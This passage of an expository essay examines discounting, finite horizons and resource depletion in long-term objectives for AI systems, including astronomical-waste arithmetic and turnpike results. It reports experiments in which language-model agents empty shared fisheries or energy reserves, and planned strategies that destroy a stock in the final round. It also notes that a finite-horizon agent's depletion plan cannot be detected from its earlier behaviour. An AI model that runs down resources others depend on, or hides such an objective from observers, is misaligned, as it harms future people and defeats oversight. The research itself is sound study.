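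But two streams can also keep overtaking each other. The stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … has running totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, while 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … has 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. Neither stays ahead, so the criterion can't rank them. In the version Lauwers describes, a stream is better if its total stays equal to or above the other's and the reverse isn't true. This version ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Lauwers regards that preference as a form of impatience, since the two streams differ only in that the first has its good generations one step earlier.

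*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no function giving each stream a single number can preserve the ranking given by the overtaking criterion, so a designer can't turn the criterion into an ordinary utility function. Chichilnisky and colleagues (2018) also object that an incomplete ranking can lead to unpredictable choices in a sequence of decisions.

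### Chichilnisky's compromise

In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky gave up equal treatment but kept two weaker safeguards. Her criterion rules out a dictatorship of the present, in which every strict preference has some date after which no change in utility could reverse it. It also rules out a dictatorship of the future, in which the same is true of changes before some date.

Discounting is a dictatorship of the present when wellbeing has upper and lower limits. Suppose yearly wellbeing lies between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and one plan's discounted total is 1 higher than another's. The weights of all years after about year 530 add up to less than 0.5, so no change to wellbeing in those years, under either or both plans, can reverse the ranking. Long-run average reward has the opposite problem, because changes to wellbeing in any finite number of years don't affect it.

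Chichilnisky's solution is to mix the two kinds of objective. For a stream that settles at some level, a simple version is

W = (1 − ω) × D + ω × L

where D is the discounted average, L is the long-run level and ω is a number between 0 and 1. In the forest example, using up the forest scores (1 − ω) × 0.3025 and keeping it scores 0.25, so the forest survives if ω is above about 0.17.

This protects the endless future as a whole but does little to protect people in any particular century. A catastrophe that begins in year 5,000 and ends in year 10,000 leaves L unchanged, and with γ at 0.99, its first year has only about 10⁻²² of today's weight in D. There may also be no best plan. If people can overuse a resource and restore it later, delaying the restoration can keep raising D without lowering L, but never restoring it loses L altogether. Hutter describes a similar problem for an undiscounted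 agent that gets a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first acts at step k. Waiting another step always increases the reward, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

### If the future is finite

All these conflicts depend on having infinitely many generations. If humanity is certain to end by some date, the plain sum of wellbeing treats every generation equally, rises with every improvement and ranks every pair of futures. The same is true without a fixed date if the expected population is finite and each person's wellbeing is bounded, which are the two conditions for Chichilnisky and colleagues' extinction discounting.

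If extinction is certain, the long-run average reward is 0 for every plan, so it can't be used to choose between them. Averaging only over the years in which people exist is no better, because it ranks a hundred years at a wellbeing of 1 followed by extinction above a billion years at 0.9.

The plain sum works only if the system is confident enough that the future is finite. If it assigns even a one-in-a-trillion chance to an endless future with a fixed positive level of wellbeing, the expected total is infinite. The expected total can be infinite even if every possible future ends, for example if the chance of lasting at least n centuries is 1/n. The system can still compare plans whose effects die out, by adding up only the differences between them. For plans with permanent effects, a designer could have the system stop counting at a distant date, but that replaces the discount factor with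 a finite horizon.

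## Discounting and the cost of delaying space settlement

Discounting matters most when a plan's benefits are enormous and slow to arrive. The largest example in the literature is the settlement of space, which could support far more people than Earth ever will, though settlers would take millions of years to reach even the nearest large galaxies. If waiting makes settlement more likely to succeed, a small increase in the chance of success can justify a delay of tens of millions of years without discounting, but only about one year at a discount rate of 1% a year.

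### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts each year without settlement as a loss, because stars keep burning and nobody uses their energy. The estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, a planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the supercluster 10³⁸.

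If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that computers could run human minds. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

These numbers seem to call for haste, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny share of what settlement could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore judges that a delay of over 10 million years would be worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. (Existential risk includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential.)

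Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, reaches a similar conclusion by estimating humanity's expected lifespan. Beckstead assumes a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and, if it does, a further 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion. These chances alone give an expected future of 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, whereas efforts to speed up progress might gain a few decades at best.

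### Galaxies that move out of reach

Delay also reduces the number of galaxies that can ever be reached, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach the more distant ones. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

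About three more galaxies move out of reach every year. As a share of the total, the loss is very small:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% (one part in 5 billion) |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, the speed of spacecraft, or what the settlers achieve in each galaxy by just one part in 5 billion.

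The number of galaxies that people could settle depends on how fast they can travel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched at 50% of the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies. At 80% they could reach 762 million, and at 99% about 4.1 billion. These figures are lower than Ord's partly because they count only bright galaxies, and partly because the probes coast and lose speed as space expands. If each probe carried a 30-gram machine able to copy itself, launching them all would use at most about six hours of the sun's energy output.

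Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common, it would be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. Lower speeds greatly reduce the total, but Ord finds that the shares in the table are similar for any steady speed above 2% of the speed of light. All these estimates assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

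### Where a 1% discounter's value lies

Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years settlers can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, infer that the matter available to humanity can grow no faster than the cube of time (and more slowly over billions of years, as space expands). Suppose each unit of settled volume produces the same amount of wellbeing every year. With a discount rate of 1%, the weighted value of year t is then proportional to

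t³ × 0.99ᵗ

In year t of settlement, the volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t while the weight falls by 1%. The two rates are equal when t is 300, so the weighted value peaks about 300 years after settlement begins. The average date, weighted by this value, is 4/0.01, or about 400 years after the start.

About 99% of the weighted value comes in the first 1,000 years. By then, settlers moving at the speed of light have covered a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. That sphere is about two parts in 10²² of the reachable universe, so almost all of the reachable universe adds practically nothing to the weighted value. Slower travel shrinks the settled volume but doesn't change these dates. At a tenth of the speed, the volume is a thousandth as large in every year, and the weighted value still peaks at 300 years. Even at a discount rate of 0.1%,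 the average date of the weighted value is only 4,000 years from the start.

The limit on growth also weakens one reason for discounting over such long periods, which is that capital earns a return. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that 2% annual growth would make the world economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger in 100,000 years. But even if all the mass of the Milky Way were turned into workers who each produced $1 million a year, the average annual return over the same period would be only about 0.08%.

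### How long a delay is worth accepting

A one-year delay moves everything that follows from settlement one year later. At 1% a year, settlement therefore loses 1% of its weighted value. If a delay of d years raises the chance of success by a proportion g, it is worth accepting when

(1 + g) × 0.99ᵈ > 1

A rise from 50% to 50.5% is a proportional gain of 1%, which justifies a delay of about one year. Without discounting, the only downside of delay in this comparison is the loss of galaxies. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting, with Ord's estimates in the last column.

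| Proportional gain in the chance of success | Discount rate of 1% | Discount rate of 0.1% | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in 5 billion | 0.6 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 year |
| 1% | 1 year | 10 years | 50 million years |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 95 years | about 500 million years |
| 100% | 69 years | 693 years | about 4 billion years |

An AI system that discounts at 1% per year would start settlement a year early even if doing so lowered the chance of success from 50% to 49.6%. Without discounting, the same system would consider this a very bad trade.

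Bostrom remarks that "some degree" of discounting would still leave the loss from delay enormous. That may be right, but the case for putting safety first depends much more on the discount rate. A 1% gain in the chance of success justifies even a thousand-year delay only if the rate is below about 0.001% a year.

The delays in the last column also leave out the risk of extinction during the wait. If humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until it settles space, each year of waiting reduces the expected value by 0.1%, even without discounting. A 1% gain in the chance of success then justifies a delay of only about ten years, and a wait of a million years would almost certainly end in extinction. Million-year delays make sense only if humanity first brings its yearly risk close to zero.

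Faster progress can sometimes also improve safety. Beckstead points out that it allowed astronomers to track dangerous asteroids sooner. In a deliberately rough calculation, Beckstead supposes that getting through the next century's development a year faster slightly lowers the chance of nuclear war. This would add about 100 expected years of civilization, far more than the year saved. Beckstead accepts that faster progress could instead reduce safety by increasing other risks.

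### When a discounter can afford to wait

The one-year figure for a 1% discount rate is based on the assumption that nearly all the value at stake comes from settlement. But avoiding extinction also protects people on Earth, who lose nothing if settlement starts later.

Suppose Earth and every star that settlers reach each support ten billion people indefinitely. The settlers travel at the speed of light, and there is one star per 250 cubic light-years, roughly the density near the sun. With a discount rate of 1%, the result depends heavily on when settlement can begin.

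| Earliest start | Value of settlement compared with Earth's | Proportional gain in survival that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 99,000 times | 1% |
| In 1,000 years | 4.3 times | 0.8% |
| In 2,000 years | 0.0002 times | 0.0002% |

If settlement can't begin for 2,000 years, an agent that discounts future benefits hardly cares about it and will delay it for a very small improvement in safety on Earth. So a positive discount rate favors settling quickly only when the large benefits are close enough to still matter after discounting.

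Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a related reversal in a model of when to launch AI far more capable than humans. In the model, a successful launch greatly extends the lives of existing people, and waiting makes the launch safer. If these people's lives become longer but no better, a 3% discount rate favors a later launch, because most of the extra years are far in the future. But if their lives also become much better, discounting favors an earlier launch, because waiting postpones an improvement that would start right away.

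### If creating people adds no value

Bostrom's 2003 case for safety assumes that creating people with good lives makes the world better. Person-affecting views reject this and count only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, so they do not treat the 10²⁹ potential lives lost with each second of delay as a loss. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease.

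A person-affecting view can also favor speed. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settlement, a long delay means that they die of old age first. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, applies this view to AI. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. Under these assumptions, launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects strongly to the paper and reads it as an argument for accelerating AI development. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the person-affecting stance wasn't necessarily correct but might be part of a more plausible view.

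Beckstead argues that strict person-affecting views have implausible implications about human extinction. More moderate versions give new people some weight, but less than they give existing people. If new lives count a tenth as much, settlement is worth a tenth as much, but each year of delay still reduces that value by the same fraction. With populations this large, the case for safety hardly changes.

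### Doubts about the numbers

The population estimates vary by many orders of magnitude. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* reports that in 2014 Bostrom put the possible total at at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people are included. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill gives an expected number of at least 10¹⁴ future lives without relying on space settlement. This estimate is based on a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century.

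These differences matter less for the choice between speed and safety than they might seem to. If value rises in proportion to population, multiplying the number of people per star by a trillion increases the loss from a year's delay and the total value of settlement by the same factor. The acceptable delay stays the same. (A bounded utility function would break this proportion.)

How long settlement lasts matters much more. Suppose it would end on a fixed date 10,000 years after the earliest possible start. If the population is constant and there is no discounting, a year's delay loses one part in 10,000 of the total value, so a 1% gain in the chance of success justifies about 100 years of delay rather than 50 million. If delaying the start delays the end equally, settlement isn't shortened at all. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that the value of faster progress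 depends crucially on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, and that we know very little about this. At a discount rate of 1%, an end date thousands of years away makes almost no difference.

### If settlement spreads suffering

All these calculations assume that lives in space settlements would be good on balance. An essay from the Sentience Institute, a research organization, describes the expected value of human expansion as "not highly positive" and gives priority to improving the quality of the future over increasing its population. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* is more hopeful, as its title indicates, but it also argues that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future comes from scenarios in which people settle space. An error about the quality of life in those settlements would therefore affect almost the whole estimate.

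If settlement would do more harm than good, a higher chance of success makes things worse. With a 1% discount rate, each year of delay reduces the weighted harm by 1%. Without discounting, each year of delay removes only one part in 5 billion of the harm, so planners would have to prevent settlement or improve the lives in it to reduce the harm substantially.

Even if settlement is good overall, improving its quality can justify a long delay. Without discounting, raising the value of settled life by 1% justifies the same 50-million-year delay as a 1% gain in the chance of success. For this reason, Beckstead rejects the rule that reducing existential risk should always come first. A lasting change in values that made the whole future slightly better might be much easier to achieve. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that such changes could last because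 values and institutions might become locked in during this century. At a discount rate of 1%, only the first few centuries of such a change would carry much weight.

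## Finite horizons and the using up of resources before the end

An objective with a fixed end date can weight every year before that date equally and still give a finite total. Everything after that date has a weight of zero, so the wellbeing of people who live then adds nothing to the score, whether there are ten billion of them or ten trillion. An agent that maximizes the score therefore has no reason to leave them anything, and it will use up resources they will need if doing so raises the score.

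### Working backward from the last step

The standard way to solve a problem with an end date is backward induction. The agent first works out the best choice in the last period, when there are no later rewards to protect. It then works out the best choice in the period before, given what it will do in the last one, and continues back to the present.

In a simple example from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. The trap has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every later step. Without an end date, jumping would be a bad choice. But if the task ends after T steps, the best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and then jump, because all the penalties would come after the end. A simulated one-legged robot in the same paper learned to hop normally until its time had almost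 run out, then throw itself forward to gain extra distance, because the fall that followed brought no penalty.

The same logic applies to resources. Suppose an agent manages a fixed stock S of some mineral, and the wellbeing of each year is the logarithm of the amount c used that year. In the last year the agent uses everything. With two years left, it chooses c to maximize ln c + ln(S − c), which gives c = S/2. If the rule with n years left is to use S/n, then with n + 1 years left the agent maximizes

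ln c + n ln(S − c)

apart from a constant. The maximum is where 1/c = n/(S − c), so c = S/(n + 1). The agent therefore always uses one over the number of remaining years. With a stock of 100 and ten years to go, it uses 10 every year and ends with nothing.

The agent treats the ten years that count equally. Because the logarithm falls without limit as c approaches zero, the agent would accept almost any sacrifice to avoid leaving one of those years with nothing, but it leaves nothing for year 11 because that year doesn't count.

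Now suppose the resource is a fish stock that grows by 5% a year, and wellbeing is proportional to the catch. In the last year the agent again takes everything. In the year before, a ton of fish is worth 1 if caught and 1.05 if left to grow, so the agent waits, and it waits in every earlier year for the same reason. Starting with 100 tons and a 50-year horizon, it catches nothing for 49 years and then takes all 1,092 tons. A stock of that size could have supplied 52 tons a year forever, for a total of more than 1,092 tons after 21 years.

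For 49 years this agent behaves exactly like a very strict conservationist, so nobody could discover the end date in its objective by watching what it catches during that time.

### Long horizons and the turnpike

A longer horizon postpones the damage, and for many renewable resources it confines the damage to the end. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month, up to that limit. The best plan for 12 months is to catch 50 tons in each of the first 11 months and all 100 tons in the last. This yields 650 tons, compared with 600 for catching 50 tons every month. With a horizon of 1,200 months, the best plan is still to catch 50 tons a month until the last month and then empty the lake. The agent still takes the extra 50 tons, even though they are now less than 0.1% of the total.

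Economists and engineers call this pattern a turnpike, after the fast road that drivers use for most of a long journey. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, describe a wide class of long-horizon problems in which the best path spends most of its time near a steady state, whatever the conditions at the start and the end. *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (2015) defines the property more exactly. For any chosen distance from the steady state, there is a limit on how long the best path spends further away than that, and this limit doesn't depend on the length of the horizon. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) calls the last stretch of the path the leaving arc, and includes an example in which the best plan spends all the money by the end date.

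Extending the horizon from 100 years to 10,000 therefore protects nearly everyone who lives in between, but the people who live after year 10,000 still inherit an empty lake. The mineral stock gets less protection because it can't renew itself. It has no steady state for the agent to stay near, so the agent runs it down from the first year, though more slowly when the horizon is longer.

### Terminal values and limits on the final stock

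The most direct fix is to add a terminal value, which is a score for whatever is left at the end. In the mineral example, suppose the terminal value is k times the logarithm of the remaining stock. With ten years to go, the agent uses S/(10 + k) each year and leaves kS/(10 + k) at the end.

| Weight k | Used each year | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
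| 990 | 0.1 | 99 |

The agent behaves as if its horizon were k years longer, so the choice of k determines how much everyone who lives after the end date counts. A designer who sets k to 1, perhaps because it looks like a neutral default, has decided that all of those people together count for as much as the people of a single year.

In the example of the fish stock growing at 5%, no value of k gives a moderate result. If each ton left at the end scores less than 1, the agent still takes everything in the last year. If each ton scores more than 1, it never catches any fish, and the people living during the 50 years get nothing.

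In principle, the correct terminal value is the total value that the best possible plan could get from the remaining stock after the end date. An agent that uses it behaves as if there were no end date. But the designer can calculate it only by solving the problem without an end date, which the horizon was supposed to avoid. A terminal value also protects only what it measures. If it depends only on the number of live fish, the agent can still ruin their spawning grounds in the last year.

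A designer could instead require a minimum final stock. If at least 100 tons of fish must remain, the agent catches 992 tons in year 50 and leaves exactly 100. This is more reliable than a weight that might be slightly too low, but the agent treats the minimum as a target and takes everything above it. It would also give up any amount of food to avoid finishing with 99 tons. And if a disease makes 100 tons unattainable, no plan meets the requirement, so the objective gives no way to rank the available plans.

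### Horizons that move and horizons that end at random

Engineers often use a rolling horizon, in which the system plans for the next N years, carries out only the first year, and then makes a new N-year plan. This often works well because the early part of a long plan heads for the steady state, as the turnpike results show, and the system never reaches the part in which it would use everything up. In the lake where fish double every month, planning two months ahead is enough to keep the fish alive.

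A rolling horizon works less well for the mineral stock. An agent with a rolling horizon of ten years uses a tenth of what remains every year, so about half is gone after seven years and 99.5% after 50. With logarithmic utility, an agent with no end date and a discount factor of 0.9 would use the stock at the same rate, so the rolling horizon has replaced the end date with an effective horizon of ten years.

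With the fish stock that grows at 5%, the agent plans every year to take everything in the last year of its plan. Each new plan ends a year later, so the agent never catches anything, much like Hutter's agent that keeps waiting for a slightly larger reward. An agent with a rolling horizon also ignores any benefit that takes longer than N years to appear. If it looks 20 years ahead, it will never plant trees that take 30 years to mature, however often it replans.

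If the end date is random, no period is known to be the last, because there is always some chance of another. As with the risk of extinction, a constant chance of ending has the same effect as a constant discount factor. In the lake example, the agent keeps catching 50 tons a month as long as the chance of ending is below 50% a month, because each ton it leaves becomes two. But if the fish grow by only 5% a year, a yearly chance above about 4.8% makes it take everything at once. If the random date ends a contract rather than humanity, the people who live after it still have a weight of zero.

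### Estimating what comes after a time limit

Many time limits in machine learning aren't meant to be part of the objective. Programmers reset a simulation every few hundred steps so that the agent experiences a variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues point out that many programs then treat the reset as a real ending, and the agent learns that nothing follows it. Their remedy changes the number that the agent's estimate moves toward after each step:

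- r, if the task has really ended
- r + γ v̂(s′) otherwise, including when time has run out

Here r is the reward just received, and v̂(s′) is the agent's estimate of the value of the next state. With this change, the one-legged robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, although its training episodes lasted only 200 steps.

Pardo and colleagues add that the method depends on reliable predictions, and recommend varied starting positions so that the agent sees more of its environment. Reliable predictions are fairly easy for a hopping robot, because step 10,000 looks much like step 100. They would be much harder for a system whose actions affect people centuries from now. Training can't include real experience of those people's lives, so nothing would correct a bad estimate. The method also brings back the discount factor, which was 0.99 in these robot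 experiments.

### Extinction without an end date

A resource can still be used up when there is no end date. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this for animal populations in the early 1970s, in papers that include *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). He found that killing off a slow-growing species could be the most profitable plan even for a single owner, without the competition between boats that is usually blamed for overfishing.

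A live animal population is an asset whose return is its growth rate. Suppose a herd worth $100 grows by 5% a year and money in the bank earns 6%. Harvesting the growth brings in $5 a year forever, while selling the whole herd and banking the money brings in $6 a year.

The result holds only if the interest rate is higher than the rate at which the species can grow, profit rises in proportion to the catch, and live animals have no value to the owner except as a future catch. It must also be profitable to hunt the last few animals. If the cost of finding them rises steeply as they become rare, the owner may stop in time to save even a very slow-growing species.

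Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that profit is proportional to the catch. They found that a discount rate above the species' growth potential then makes extinction optimal only if the stock starts out small. But if a species can't recover once it falls below some minimum number, driving a small enough stock to extinction can be optimal at any discount rate.

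An AI system that managed a forest or a fishery for profit would face the same comparison. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it would have a reason to use up only those resources that grow by less than about 1% a year. At 10%, it would have a reason to use up many more species.

### Language models that share a resource

Most experiments with language models test whether they can sustain a shared resource at all, not whether they would use it up before a known end date. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced the best-known of these tests, GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake like the one described above, with 100 tons of fish that double every month. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what the others caught and then discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for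 a pasture and a river.

Runs lasted at most 12 months, but the instructions didn't mention this limit. They gave each fisherman the goal of optimizing income "in the long run over many months". The resource lasted all 12 months in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, 47% with Claude 3 Opus and 40% with GPT-4 Turbo, but in none of the runs with eight of the other models. Several emptied the lake in the first month.

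The agents weren't told when the run would end, so a rush before the end can't explain these failures. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't predict the combined effect of everyone's catches. When the researchers added one sentence stating how much each agent could take without shrinking the stock, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

The survival rate also doesn't show whether a group rushes to use up the lake before the end. Emptying the lake in month 1 counts as surviving for one month, so a group that empties it in month 12, the last month, gets a perfect score.

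Newer models still have trouble when resources are scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 by having four copies of each model share a renewable energy reserve for 24 rounds, again with a hidden end date. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply running, and the agents couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve, although the agents could have avoided this by using less.

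Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these results with computed agents that care only about their own supply. Such agents run the reserve down about as badly as the language models did when their discount factor is 0.90, but preserve it when the factor is 0.95, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the outcome. Poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same result, so the comparison doesn't show that the models discount at a rate of 0.90. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but made no clear difference to the other two models.

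Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They use a model's choices in three games to estimate its discount factor, the probability that it looks only one step ahead, and the weight it gives to the environment. They found that preferences measured with standard survey-style tasks didn't consistently predict models' behavior in the games.

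Letting the agents make rules may help, but only when there is enough food for all of them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models in groups of five agents that fished a lake for up to 12 rounds. An agent that caught too little and had no savings left dropped out permanently. With plenty of fish, 52.5% of groups lasted to the end without anyone starving, and 75% did when the agents could write laws and vote on them, though this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five, the rates were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because the groups shared it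 and kept all five members.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies, and then code them, for a game in which players harvest a shared stock either gently or intensively. They told the models how long the game would last. Over 20 rounds, the group gets its highest possible score by harvesting gently for 19 rounds and destroying the stock in the last by taking everything. This scores 5% more than harvesting gently in every round, which leaves the stock intact.

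In shorter test games, the strategies that all three models wrote from a selfish point of view almost always harvested intensively in the final round. Among the strategies meant to benefit the group, only Gemini's tended strongly to do the same. The instructions required the models to say what they would do in the last round, which may have drawn their attention to it.

Less capable models may not act differently in the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used a game in which four players can each put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot. The largest model (32 billion parameters) contributed about 2 to 3 tokens more when the end was random than when it was fixed. But it almost never cut its contribution in the final round, even when the instructions identified that round. Teo notes that more powerful models in another benchmark stopped cooperating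 in the last round, and suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models. If so, a weak model could leave a resource intact at the end date because it fails to work out that using it up would better serve its objective, and a stronger model with the same objective would deplete it.

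## Discounting that changes with delay, and plans that do not hold

An agent with a rolling horizon can plan every year to catch its fish later and never catch any. Discounting can cause the same failure if the discount rate depends on how far in the future an outcome is. People often discount this way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a typical example: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 a day later.

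### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome after a delay of t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k controls how fast the weight falls. With k at 1, a reward of size A is worth

V = A/(1 + t)

The first step of delay cuts the weight by half, while the tenth cuts it by only 9%. Suppose an agent that discounts this way can have either 100 at time 10 or 150 at time 12.

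| Seen from | 100 at time 10 | 150 at time 12 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 150 |
| Time 7 | 25 | 25 | Tie |
| Time 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The agent's preference reverses after time 7, although neither reward has changed. This can't happen with a constant discount factor, because the two extra steps always discount the larger reward by γ² relative to the smaller one. An agent with a constant γ prefers 150 at every date if γ is above about 0.816, and 100 at every date if γ is lower.

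Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version with the weights

1, βγ, βγ², βγ³, …

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything except the present. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, next year has a weight of 0.495 and the year after that 0.490. Nearly all the impatience lies between now and the next step, which makes this a convenient model of present bias. With these values, the agent in the example plans to wait for the 150 right up to time 10, when it can have the 100 immediately and takes it.

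### Which rules keep an agent to its plans

Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids these reversals. As time passes, two rewards one step apart both get closer, but the gap between them stays the same. For the agent never to change its mind about which it prefers, whatever their sizes, the ratio between their weights must be the same at every delay. Each step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same number, γ.

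Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that only delay matters. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent's plans hold in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onward

The agent may rescale all its remaining weights together, which never affects a ranking, but it must not change the ratios between them. If the ratio between the weights on two dates changes, the agent will rank some pair of rewards on those dates differently than it did before. Small changes do little harm, though. Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on the resulting loss, which depends on how much the weights shift from one date to the next, so rounding errors in γ can't cause serious reversals.

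Time consistency is therefore different from restarting the same discounting rule at each date. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) treats these as two independent properties and points out that, under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both.

| Rule | Same rule afresh at each date | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic, counted from today | Yes | No |
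| Rolling horizon | Yes | No |
| Fixed end date | No | Yes |
| Weight of 1/(k(k+1)) on date k | No | Yes |

The last rule makes an agent more farsighted with age, and Hutter notes that weights of this kind still lead to consistent plans. But the weights depend on when the agent starts counting. If each step is a year, a system that has run for a century gives the year a century from now about 25% of the current year's weight, while a new copy gives it 0.02%. An owner who replaces the system every few years would bring back the reversals, because each replacement starts counting from 1 again.

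Uncertainty about the risk of extinction can also produce hyperbolic weights. If the risk per step is constant but unknown, and higher risks are exponentially less likely, the chance of surviving until time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues use this result in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) to argue that hyperbolic discounting can be reasonable.

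But the result doesn't justify the reversals. Surviving is evidence that the risk is low, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) shows that the expected risk falls as time passes. With k at 1, an agent that has reached time 10 has an 11 in 13 chance of reaching time 12. The 150 is then worth about 127, so the agent still waits for it. It would change its mind only if it went back to its original estimate of the risk despite having survived.

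### Re-planning, predicting and binding

Suppose an AI system controls a fund that it can spend only once, to save 10 lives now, 100 lives in year 10 or 150 lives in year 12. The system discounts lives saved after a delay of t years by a factor of 1/(1 + t). When it spends the fund depends on how it deals with its own later choices.

| Agent | What it does | Lives saved | Value seen from year 0 |
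|---|---|---|---|
| Re-planner | Plans to wait until year 12, then spends the fund in year 10 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Predictor | Spends the fund now | 10 | 10 |
| Binder | Locks the fund until year 12 | 150 | 11.5, less the cost of the lock |

The re-planner makes the best plan at each date and assumes it will follow that plan. The predictor knows it would spend the money in year 10, which it now values at only 9.1 lives, so it prefers to save 10 people today. The binder removes its own later choice and would give up as many as 1.5 lives today for a reliable way to do so.

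The predictor saves the fewest people here, but in other cases it can do far better than a re-planner. Suppose a shelter costs 10 units of wellbeing in the year it is built and provides 2 units in every later year up to year 1,000. A re-planner has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β at 0.5 and γ at 1. Building the shelter in year 0 scores 990, and building it in year 1 scores 994, because the delay halves the weight of the cost. The re-planner postpones the work, faces the same comparison a year later and never builds the shelter.

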